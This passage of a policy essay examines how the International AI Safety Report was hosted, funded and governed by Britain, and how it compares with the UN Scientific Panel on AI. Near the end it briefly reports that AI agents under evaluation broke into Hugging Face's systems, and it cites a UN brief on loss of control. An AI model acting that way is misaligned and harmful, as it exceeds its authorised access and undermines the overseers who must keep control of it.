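A standing body needs rules about who belongs, who pays, who chairs it, where its staff work and what they may study. The United States and China could have disagreed over any of these. A single report, whose chair Britain had already appointed, left much less to argue about.

In ChinaTalk's *Matt Clifford*, an interview recorded after the summit, Clifford said that Bletchley had aimed for a global agreement that included China, which the organisers had expected from the start to be "thin", and a thicker one among Western countries. He also thought Britain had been lucky with the timing, because China was readier to talk in late 2023, when American export controls seemed to be working and it felt behind in AI. He wasn't sure that even the Bletchley Declaration would have been possible the following May. If he was right, Britain had good reason to take the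 agreement it could get quickly and avoid a long negotiation over a new organisation.

Clifford's evidence to MPs also helps explain how China came to support the Report. There were two sets of meetings on 2 November. Sunak chaired one on testing for "like-minded" countries, which excluded China. Michelle Donelan, as secretary of state, chaired the other for ministers from all the countries, and the Report was its main product. Clifford said China took part in this second meeting and signed up. He called the Report a "track 2" process, a diplomatic term for contact between experts who don't represent their governments. Rival governments often find such contact easier than formal talks because it commits them to less.

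There is no sign that either country objected to a panel. Both were members of the IPCC, so neither could have objected in principle to scientific panels that include governments. Clifford found officials in Beijing more willing to talk than he had expected and said that China was very keen for its academics to attend the summit. When the committee's chair, Greg Clark, asked what had been hardest to agree on, Clifford would not discuss the negotiations themselves. He did not mention the panel, but he named three themes on which big questions remained: open-source models, how broadly to define safety, and the gap between the few countries that make advanced AI and the many that only use it.

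The disagreement over what safety means might still have made a panel harder to set up. Countries can accept a narrow scope in one report, but a permanent body with the same scope would keep leaving out the subjects that many of them care about most. Pouget and colleagues similarly think that any assessment confined to the risks of advanced AI would frustrate countries more worried about missing out on the technology, possibly including China and France.

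The best evidence would be the US and Chinese replies to the paper Britain circulated in October about the panel. If either government asked for changes to the panel, this explanation would be much stronger and would fit the dates better than most of the others. At present it rests on assumptions about what diplomats would have objected to.

### Was the panel only postponed?

Some well-informed people did not think that Britain had dropped the panel. Gill listed an advisory panel modelled on the IPCC among the summit's results. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was one of the seven people who wrote the IPAIS proposal. In *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (2023), he wrote that the scientists under Bengio could be "the first step toward a permanent organization" that would assess advanced AI for the world's governments.

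Cuéllar knew more about the summit than most outsiders. He attended its final closed session, and he wrote that staff at the Carnegie Endowment, which he ran, had worked with the British government behind the scenes and argued for an international panel of experts. British officials are therefore more likely to have heard the ideas in the IPAIS outline before Carnegie published it. Carnegie's involvement also gave Cuéllar a reason to see the result as progress towards his own proposal. His account is not reliable on every detail. He wrote that China joined the commitment to test models before release, but Clifford told MPs that this commitment was never open to China.

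In his closing speech, Sunak said that a panel had been agreed and called the report "inaugural", which supports the same reading. The chair's statement also supports it, because it aimed to sustain a shared understanding "as capabilities continue to increase", and one report could not do that for long. On this view, Britain began with the part of the plan it could deliver in six months and left the organisation for later. Huw Roberts had recommended much the same when he argued that AI was not ready for an IPCC.

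The panel was "postponed" in the sense that nobody ruled out a permanent one. The word is harder to defend if it means that Britain intended to return to the idea. Further reports could be produced without a panel, and the published texts give no date, budget or procedure for creating one. Pouget and colleagues regard the Report's initial one-year mandate as an implicit admission that later editions might need a different form, but that is not a plan for a panel. A British paper from late 2023 setting out the steps from Bengio's report to a permanent body would show that Britain did intend to create one.

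Eric Schmidt, who had proposed IPAIS with Cuéllar and Suleyman, does not seem to have thought the summit had produced what they wanted. On 28 November, at an event in Washington, he was still calling for an international organisation of experts like the IPCC, according to Axios (2023).

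## What British hosting implied

The Bletchley summit created no organisation to produce the Report, so the British government did the job itself. DSIT commissioned the Report, set its rules and supplied the Secretariat through the AI Safety Institute. Britain also owns the text. The 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues is marked "Crown owned", and questions about it go to a DSIT mailbox still named "State of Science". But the Open Government Licence lets anyone copy and adapt nearly all of the text, so another organisation that took over the Report could start from the existing chapters.

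By 2026 the Secretariat was partly Canadian. Of the fourteen members listed in that year's edition, nine were at the institute in Britain and five were at Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal.

### What it cost and who paid

Britain's published contracts for the Report total just under £1 million. The first, worth £200,000, went to Mila for the interim and final versions of the first edition. According to the UK government's award notice, officials concluded that contract on 16 August 2024. The interim report had come out three months earlier, so Mila must have done some of the work without a contract or under another arrangement. Officials did not invite other bids, on the grounds that only Mila could supply the services "owing to technical reasons".

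The second edition cost much more. DSIT's *International Resource* (2025), a notice published that April, sets out a £720,000 contract for Mila to hire and pay the specialists who would write the text, along with designers, proofreaders and a copyeditor. DSIT confirmed the award in May, for work from June 2025 to the end of March 2026. It also gave a translation company a £62,820 contract (DSIT, 2025). Some of the extra money may have gone on two shorter reports, the Key Updates of October and November 2025. Bengio's office introduced these because the field was "evolving too quickly for a single annual Report", according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025).

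The contracts don't cover the salaries of the civil servants in the Secretariat, so the full cost was higher. The Report still cost little compared with the institute's £100 million budget. Other governments contributed their nominees' time, but they don't seem to have published any payments towards the Report.

DSIT also explained in its April notice why the money went through Mila. The department considered it essential that the writers answer to Bengio as chair, and thought that contracting them through "Yoshua's organisation" would create a direct link. The arrangement also meant that the writers would not be working for the department of a British minister who might object to what they wrote.

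It also put Bengio in an unusual position. He chose the writers, and the money to pay them went without competition to Mila, where he was scientific director. The notices contain no sign that he benefited personally, and DSIT recorded that it had prepared a conflicts assessment, which the notice does not include. The overlap had shrunk by November 2025, when Bengio was Mila's scientific adviser and scientific director of LawZero, a non-profit he had founded to work on safer AI.

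According to the notice, Bengio was "a direct Ministerial Appointment", and the secretary of state had agreed to extend his term by twelve months. A British minister therefore decided whether Bengio stayed on as chair, though Bengio had the final say on the text.

### The advantages of a British host

Britain could start at once, with its own money and staff, and it delivered the interim report about six months after the summit.

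Britain also had people who understood the subject, though it had recruited most of them only recently. Ian Hogarth, chair of the AI Security Institute, recalled in its *Fourth progress report*, from May 2024, that DSIT had a single AI researcher when he arrived in June 2023. Eleven months later the institute had more than thirty technical researchers. Pouget and colleagues called the knowledgeable secretariat "a significant boon" to the Report and doubted that the UN could easily build one like it.

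It is harder to judge how much the institute's contacts with AI companies helped the Report. By May 2024 the institute had tested at least one frontier model before release, so its staff knew things about the newest systems that most academics didn't. But the writers relied on published sources, and Pouget and colleagues point out that the Report had no mechanism for using classified or proprietary data. If a company told the institute in confidence that an unreleased model could help someone make a pathogen, the writers couldn't include that. The contacts probably helped in smaller ways, such as finding reviewers at the companies or recognising when a published claim was out of date.

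The companies can also withdraw their cooperation. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that the institute relies on their goodwill because it has no legal power to make them share their models. This gives the host a reason to avoid offending the companies whose products the Report assesses. The institute also publishes its own research on AI risks, so the writers may have to judge the work of the organisation that supplies their Secretariat. Bengio's control of the text is the main safeguard against both conflicts of interest.

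### The objections to a British host

In August 2024, Pouget and colleagues complained that Britain had "unilaterally established the procedures" and given the chair full editorial control. DSIT later wrote that the panel had agreed to the rules, but even if so, the countries did not draft them together. Pouget and colleagues also objected that only a few dozen countries took part, most of them rich.

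The second complaint still applied in 2026. Three of the 29 countries with a nominee on the panel are African: Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. The writing team was even less varied. Nearly all of its 33 members worked at institutions in Europe or North America, about a third of them in Britain. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation, was an exception. The reviewers were more varied and included the African Centre for Technology Studies and Digital Umuganda, a Rwandan company.

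Bengio chose the writing team, so moving the Secretariat to another country would not necessarily have changed it. He was also recruiting from a field with many of its specialist organisations in London, Oxford and the San Francisco area. A host organisation with more members from poorer countries might have pressed him to recruit more widely, or set him quotas, as the IPCC does for its author teams.

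Britain sometimes presented the Report as its own work. Hogarth's progress report lists it as the third of the institute's "products", after safety tests and a piece of software, and credits the UK with "coordinating 30 countries". The institute was new and had a budget to defend, so it understandably wanted credit, but an official in Nairobi or Beijing could have concluded that the Report was a British assessment with foreign advisers.

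The best reply to that official is that Britain had no more power over the wording than any other country. Each had one nominee on the panel, and the rules gave DSIT no right to change the text. Pouget and colleagues complained about the procedures but seem to have valued this independence, since they wanted any successor to give editorial control to a group of independent academics too, and to let governments do little more than endorse the questions.

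Britain's real power came from choosing the chair, paying for the writing and deciding whether there would be another edition. A minister can't use those powers to delete a finding, but a chair who hopes for another year in the job has a reason to avoid displeasing the government that must approve it. There is no public evidence that a minister put pressure on Bengio. He also had some power, because his resignation would have embarrassed the government that had appointed him.

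### "Commissioned" and "mandated"

Official accounts differ on whose project the Report is. Bengio's office described it as "commissioned by the UK Government" in a press release of 3 February 2026, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Three days later, Bengio and colleagues wrote on his website that the series was "mandated by the nations attending" the Bletchley summit. The UK government's *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, from January 2025, also calls the Report "mandated by more than 30 countries" and describes DSIT's part as only "operational support".

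The summit texts and later events suggest that Britain commissioned the Report itself, rather than receiving a mandate from the countries at Bletchley. Britain extended the chair's term, awarded the contracts and continued the series after its first year, and there is no published record of the other countries voting on any of this. If so, Britain can stop whenever it likes, and the others have no grounds for complaint. Under a mandate, Britain would be acting on their behalf and ought to consult them before closing or moving the Report.

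"Mandated" is partly accurate, because governments nominated experts and wanted the Report to exist. Calling the Report mandated may also make it more useful abroad, because a minister can more easily rely on an assessment that their own government asked for. Pouget and colleagues put it more accurately when they say that the British government commissioned the Report "with support from" the other governments.

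### Changes of government in Britain and the American refusal

Because the Report depended on one government, a change of government could have ended it. Sunak lost the general election of July 2024, two months after the interim report came out. The Labour government that replaced his had no particular reason to protect his projects, but it kept the Report. Peter Kyle, the new secretary of state, welcomed the full first edition in January 2025, and the government then extended Bengio's appointment and more than tripled Mila's contract.

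On 14 February 2025, two weeks after the first edition came out, Labour renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The Report kept "safety" in its title. Bengio attributed the narrower scope of the 2026 edition to "extensive consultation" and a wish to complement the new UN Scientific Panel. No published document connects the narrower scope with the institute's new name, though it might look like a shift to suit the host's new priorities.

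The government has changed again since the 2026 edition. Andy Burnham was prime minister by 29 November 2026, when the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to him. The parliamentary committee that covers AI now examines a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, so DSIT has apparently become part of a larger ministry. Labour's decision in 2024 to keep the Report is encouraging, but it doesn't bind the new department.

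American politics had a more visible effect. The United States had a nominee on the panel for the first edition. It commented on earlier drafts of the second, according to Bengio, but it declined to back the final version. The Department of Commerce, where the previous American nominees had worked, did not explain the decision when a reporter asked.

The Trump administration may have disliked something in the text, or it may have wanted less to do with international bodies in general, since in January 2026 the United States left the Paris Agreement and the World Health Organization and announced that it was leaving the IPCC. The second explanation seems more likely, because nobody has identified a passage the Americans objected to. If so, a different host would probably not have kept the United States involved either.

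The United States' refusal to back the 2026 edition did little practical damage. Backing the Report had never meant endorsing its findings, so the United States was mainly refusing to be associated with it. The refusal could have blocked publication in an organisation that decided by consensus, but here the United States had no veto and, as far as is known, no contribution to withhold. The leading American companies still reviewed the edition, and many of the writers worked at American universities. However, the Report lost its formal connection with the government that has the most power over the leading AI companies, and Bengio said that a wider consensus would have been better.

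### The search for a permanent home

In a January 2025 press release, Britain promised to keep the Secretariat until the Report had a long-term home. It said that talks at the UN and in the network of AI safety institutes, along with other consultations, would inform the choice. Britain set no date for the handover and didn't specify who had to agree. This protected the Report from a sudden end but removed any urgency for somebody else to take over. The French minister for AI, Clara Chappaz, said in the same press release that the work must continue in the long term, but she didn't offer to host it.

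Pouget and colleagues had already examined who might host the Report. They wanted a host with committed long-term funding and a lasting mandate, and they judged the candidates on four criteria. Competence covers resources, expertise, experience and connections. Independence means drawing on several governments and companies without being controlled by any of them. Robustness means that political or commercial disputes involving the host, its members or its funders don't distort the work. Global inclusiveness means support from a wide range of countries, or at least from those most involved in developing and using advanced AI.

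The comparison covered three candidates: the network of safety institutes, the OECD and the International Science Council, a non-governmental organisation that coordinates scientific bodies worldwide. Its ratings were intended only as a first indication.

| Candidate, as rated by Pouget and colleagues | Competence | Independence | Robustness | Global inclusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
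| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

They did not rate Britain, but by their criteria it would presumably score well on competence. Its score on independence would depend on how much one trusts the chair's control of the text. The 2026 edition falls short of their minimum for inclusiveness because the United States did not support it.

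The network of institutes was the natural successor in 2024, since one of its members already ran the Report. Pouget and colleagues rated it strong on robustness because it was small and mostly technical, which made dramatic disagreements less likely. That rating now looks too generous. In November 2026, Euronews' *US centre for AI safety left leaderless* (2026) reported that the American member had lost its leader as the White House drew it closer. The network has also dropped "safety" from its name. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) calls it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and lists its members as nine countries and the EU, including the United States but not China. Handing the Report to this network would give a role in running it to the United States, the one country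 that withdrew its support, but not to China, which has had a nominee on the panel from the start.

The OECD has the best record of producing technical reports every year. It has also moved closer to the Report since 2024, taking a seat on the panel and then helping to develop the scenarios and forecasts in the 2026 edition. But its 38 members are mostly rich countries allied with the West. China is only a "Key Partner", as are Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa. The OECD also generally decides by consensus, so the United States, as a member, could probably keep the Report out if it wanted to.

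The International Science Council avoids most of these problems because governments don't run it. However, it often raises money project by project, and Pouget and colleagues doubted that it could deal with AI companies from a position of strength. Funding may be easier to find than replacements for the institute's staff and contacts. Mila's contract for the second edition was £720,000, which several governments or foundations could share.

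Pouget and colleagues advised against giving the Report to the UN, because they wanted the UN to work on a broader assessment with its member states and feared that running both would compromise the Report's independence. They added that if only one process were possible, a UN-led scientific report would probably be the most viable. They also advised Britain to continue the Report until a successor was ready, which it did.

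By early December 2026, nobody seems to have announced a new host or a third edition. Mila's contract was due to end on 31 March, and the government does not appear to have published another. Planning for the second edition began in February 2025, a year before publication, and DSIT published the contract notice in April. On that schedule, a third edition for early 2027 would have had a contract months ago. The government may have paid for the work in some other way, or it may be planning to publish later. Its January 2025 promise still stands, but it covers the Secretariat, which can't produce an edition without writers.

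British attention has turned to the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, calls for new laws on frontier AI, partly because voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee the institute access to new models. Its summary doesn't mention the International AI Safety Report. Alongside its own report, the committee asked for evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention on AI safety in 2027. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) also calls on Britain to use the G20 to seek international guardrails, but warns that Britain needs the support of the United States and China.

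A convention would be easier to negotiate if the parties shared an account of the risks, so the government has a reason to keep the Report going, but it has not said whether it will. In a written answer of 27 November, recorded in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore said that AI would be "at the heart of" the presidency and that the government would publish its full priorities after the G20 summit in Miami.

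## The United Nations panel of 2025 and 2026

While Britain kept the Report going edition by edition, the United Nations set up a standing panel of AI experts, the UN Scientific Panel, with 40 members from 37 countries. It published a preliminary report in July 2026. Because its members write their own report, the panel is closer than Bengio's Report to what Sunak described at the Royal Society in October 2023.

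### How the UN agreed on a panel

Guterres had convened the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI for a year, starting in the week before the Bletchley summit. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) set out the body's final recommendations, the first of which was an international scientific panel of 30 to 50 members. Both governments and the experts themselves could make nominations. The advisory body had considered the IPCC, UNSCEAR and IPBES as precedents, but thought none of them suited AI well enough to copy. The body wanted the panel to reach its findings independently and to build on other assessments, including the one Britain had commissioned.

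The advisory body argued for using the UN mainly because many countries were absent from other AI initiatives. It examined seven non-UN initiatives, including the Bletchley Declaration, and found that 118 countries had joined none of them.

On 22 September 2024, the UN's member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation in which they committed to creating the panel. They wanted it to have "balanced geographic representation" and to draw on existing initiatives, according to the ITU's *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity*. They did not specify how many members it would have, who would choose them or whether governments would approve what they wrote.

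Settling these questions took eleven months. Consultations began in January 2025, and the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* lists a first full draft in March and a fifth reading by 12 May. Tony Oweke, who had negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, described the main dispute for the Council on Foreign Relations. The bloc wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and to have more say in nominating experts. Richer countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. Most of the governments at Bletchley were rich, so an approval procedure might have had little support there even if Britain had proposed one. However, their positions in 2025 are only weak evidence of what they wanted in 2023.

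*Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggested a compromise in which independent experts would draft the annual report and a council of 40 states would review it. The council could change the wording only if two-thirds of its members voted for each amendment, and states that disagreed could add dissenting footnotes. This would have given governments a say in the text without letting one or two of them delay it. The UN did not adopt the idea.

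The UN General Assembly created the panel on 26 August 2025 by passing resolution 79/325 without a vote. The United States could have demanded a vote. At the same meeting, it forced one on a routine text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

### The members and the American objection

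Anyone could apply to join the panel during a five-week open call in the autumn of 2025, which drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Secretary-General recommends 40 people, and the General Assembly appoints them for three years. No more than two can share a nationality or an employer. The Secretary-General must give "due consideration" to names that governments put forward, but no government has a seat to fill, unlike on the Report's Expert Advisory Panel.

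In February 2026, the US representative asked for a recorded vote on the panel's 40 nominees and called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She urged the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" new technologies. The panel has no power to regulate, so the United States was objecting to the UN working on AI at all rather than to how the panel would assess the science.

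The Assembly appointed the members on 12 February by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, a managing director at the state-owned bank Sberbank.

The vote came nine days after the Report's 2026 edition was published. The United States had also declined to back that edition, so its objections evidently extended beyond projects hosted by Britain. Two American professors, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, still sit on the UN panel in a personal capacity.

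Britain's representative asked the new members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish the result. The British government had published such rules for the Report three months before its first edition. The UN resolution contains almost nothing on these points. According to Oweke, this is because governments couldn't agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text. At the IPCC, a plenary of member governments decides the rules of procedure, but the UN's AI panel has no equivalent.

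Governments agreed more readily that the panel should be independent of technology companies. A June 2025 draft of the UN General Assembly resolution only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, but the final version requires it. Even so, four of the 40 members work for large American companies: Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members*.

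The panel's funding has also drawn criticism. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, alleged that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. The resolution requires members to disclose their interests and asks for donations to be public, but it doesn't bar donors who have invested in AI.

### The preliminary report

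The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and elected two co-chairs, Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who had won the Nobel Peace Prize. In its preliminary report of 1 July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) covered the benefits of AI as well as the risks in seven areas, including health, jobs, human rights and child safety. It left out military uses because the resolution excludes them. The preliminary report also covered education and democracy, which Ciarán Seoighe had wanted the Report to cover in 2024, along with human rights.

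Like the Report, the preliminary report makes no policy recommendations. Governments discuss policy at a separate annual meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where the panel presents its findings. The first meeting took place in Geneva a few days after publication.

The panel's text does not need approval from governments or the UN. The panel had full discretion over the content, which represents a "broad consensus" of its 40 members, though none has to endorse every point. Up to twice a year, the co-chairs answer questions in the General Assembly, where governments can comment on the work but can't change the text.

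At the launch, a reporter compared the panel with the IPCC and asked whether its lack of recommendations made it too limited. Bengio replied that truth gets distorted when people mix it with preferences, and cited the "political wrangling around the executive summary of the IPCC", according to an automatic transcript by the United Nations. He said that people who had seen this had advised the panel to keep science and policy apart. This is the clearest criticism of the IPCC's approval sessions by anyone in charge of either project, but he made it almost three years after Bletchley, and it doesn't show that he made the same point to British officials in 2023.

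The resolution provided no new money for staff and told the Secretary-General to find them "within existing resources". Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund contributed money or help in kind. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the panel's secretariat, although Oweke recalls that governments had not wanted to leave the job to that office. Nine officials from across the UN served as rapporteurs for the preliminary report. Three people from the United Nations University helped draft and edit it, and answered to the panel on content. DSIT had a similar aim when it paid the Report's writers through Mila.

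The table compares the UN panel with Sunak's proposal, the Report and the IPCC.

| Feature | Sunak's proposal, October 2023 | The Report | UN Scientific Panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular synthesis | One report, with more implied | Full editions in 2025 and 2026, none announced since | Every year | Every five to seven years |
| Standing body | Not stated | No | Yes, with a review due in 2027 | Yes |
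| Governments as members | No, but those at the summit nominate experts | No, but they nominate advisers | No, but the General Assembly appoints the experts | Yes, 195 of them |
| Governments approve the text | Not mentioned | No | No | Yes, line by line for the summary |
| Who writes | The nominated experts | A group chosen by the chair | The 40 members | Authors chosen by the Bureau from nominees |
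| Scope | "AI Science" | Capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI | Benefits, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Climate change |

The UN panel has the permanence that the Report lacks, but it is no closer than the Report to the IPCC's model of government approval. Its permanence is also conditional, because the General Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms of reference during a 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, more than a year before the current members' terms end.

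### How long each body took

The Report took six and a half months from the agreement at Bletchley on 2 November 2023 to the interim report on 17 May 2024. The UN Scientific Panel took a little over 21 months from the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024 to the preliminary report on 1 July 2026, more than three times as long.

Writing the report accounts for very little of the difference. Governments spent eleven months negotiating the resolution, and finding and appointing the members took another five and a half. The members met three weeks later and published the report just under four months after that. Ressa said at the launch that they had written it "in about a month and a half".

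These figures support Britain's argument about speed in one respect. At the UN's pace, a panel agreed at Bletchley would have published nothing until August 2025, long after the Seoul summit and six months after the Paris summit. Negotiating a new organisation with the whole world first would have been the wrong way to get a report by May 2024.

But Britain was dealing with a smaller group of countries than the UN, and by 1 February 2024 it had nominations from thirty countries, the EU and the UN. If those nominees had met that day and worked as fast as the UN panel later did, they would have finished around the end of May, two weeks after the interim report came out and slightly too late for the Seoul summit. Speed was therefore a good reason to avoid a long negotiation, but a much weaker reason not to let the nominees write the report.

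The comparison somewhat favors a panel. The main part of the UN panel's preliminary report is under forty pages long, and the panel could draw on two full editions of the Report and much more published research than existed in early 2024. It also had a co-chair who had done this kind of work before. Nominees starting from scratch in 2024 might well have needed longer.

Before the appointments, UN News (2026) suggested that political tensions could make consensus difficult for such a large and varied group. Ressa said afterwards that differences between nations were not the hardest part. She described the result as "the minimum we all agree on", so the members may have agreed quickly partly by leaving out what they disagreed about.

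### The proposal for two tracks

In August 2024, a month before the Global Digital Compact, Pouget and colleagues argued that no single body could assess AI for the world. Involving many countries builds political support but slows the work. Covering many subjects gives more countries a reason to take part but leaves less room for depth. Relying on peer-reviewed research makes an assessment more rigorous but leaves out what AI companies know about their newest systems. They therefore proposed two assessments, each with different weaknesses.

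The first would be a broad UN assessment of AI's risks and benefits on a cycle of several years. Scientists and governments would produce it together, much as they do at the IPCC. Pouget and colleagues thought the long process of reaching agreement would itself be valuable, because the officials who took part would carry the findings into other negotiations. The second would be a narrow report on the risks of advanced AI, published at least once a year. Independent academics would control the text, and governments might only endorse the questions. It would continue Bengio's Report, but with a permanent host institution.

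Pouget and colleagues wanted the teams behind the two reports to cooperate without depending on each other. The UN could formally request the narrow report every year as evidence for its own, and the two teams could share advisers or staff. But waiting for the UN would slow the narrow report, and if the UN relied on it too heavily, some countries might feel excluded and reject the result.

There are now two assessments, one broad and one narrow, but neither has the form that Pouget and colleagues wanted. The Report still has no permanent home. Scientists write the UN panel's annual reports without governments. Pouget and colleagues had warned against a similar arrangement, fearing it would weaken the treatment of AI risks and still not gain governments' support. Trager, who worked on both proposals, had offered a way to involve governments in the text, but the UN did not adopt it.

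Their first fear has not come true so far. The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI mainly warns that safeguards can't keep up with AI's growing capabilities. The panel then devoted its first thematic brief to loss of control, a core subject of Bengio's Report. Over the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), concluded on 21 September that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could reliably control such agents. The panel responded to the incident within a few months at most, but it released the brief unedited, and Oweke notes that briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports.

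It is too early to judge the second fear. Governments have had the preliminary report for five months, and the next annual report is due for the second Global Dialogue in May 2027. Even if governments cite both, the UN panel's speed weakens part of the case for a separate report. Pouget and colleagues expected the UN to be too slow and too broad to deal properly with advanced AI. The UN panel is no longer clearly slower than the Report, but it is still broad, so the Report can go into more technical depth.

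There doesn't seem to be a formal agreement between the two bodies. Pouget and colleagues pointed out that a good outside report can influence the UN without one, as the British government's Stern Review of the economics of climate change did. The Report has similarly influenced the UN panel, which cites the 2026 edition for one of its main ideas, the "evidence dilemma", in which governments that wait for firm evidence about AI may get it too late to act on it.

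### Bengio's two roles

Bengio has much less power at the UN than over the Report, where he has the final say. The other members of the UN panel elected him, he shares the post with Ressa, and he can't pick his colleagues or overrule them.

His two roles make cooperation easier, and Pouget and colleagues had recommended sharing experts. Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras also contributed to the Report's 2026 edition and sits on the UN panel. According to Mila, several members of its community also contributed to the UN's preliminary report.

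The overlap makes it harder to treat the two assessments as independent, because Bengio helped to lead both groups and one drew on the other's work. A minister who reads similar warnings about loss of control in both might think that two separate groups of scientists had reached the same view. The agreement is still some evidence for the warnings, because most of the UN panel's members had no obligation to Bengio and had to be persuaded. Ressa said that the most contested findings needed the most evidence and the most negotiation.

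Outside the two bodies, Bengio is co-president of LawZero, which is trying to develop safer AI. When the UN panel published its brief in September, he said the incident raised "serious questions about the way AI agents are currently trained". He may well be right, but LawZero has more to offer if current methods are unsafe. The UN panel's 39 other members can challenge him on such views before it publishes.
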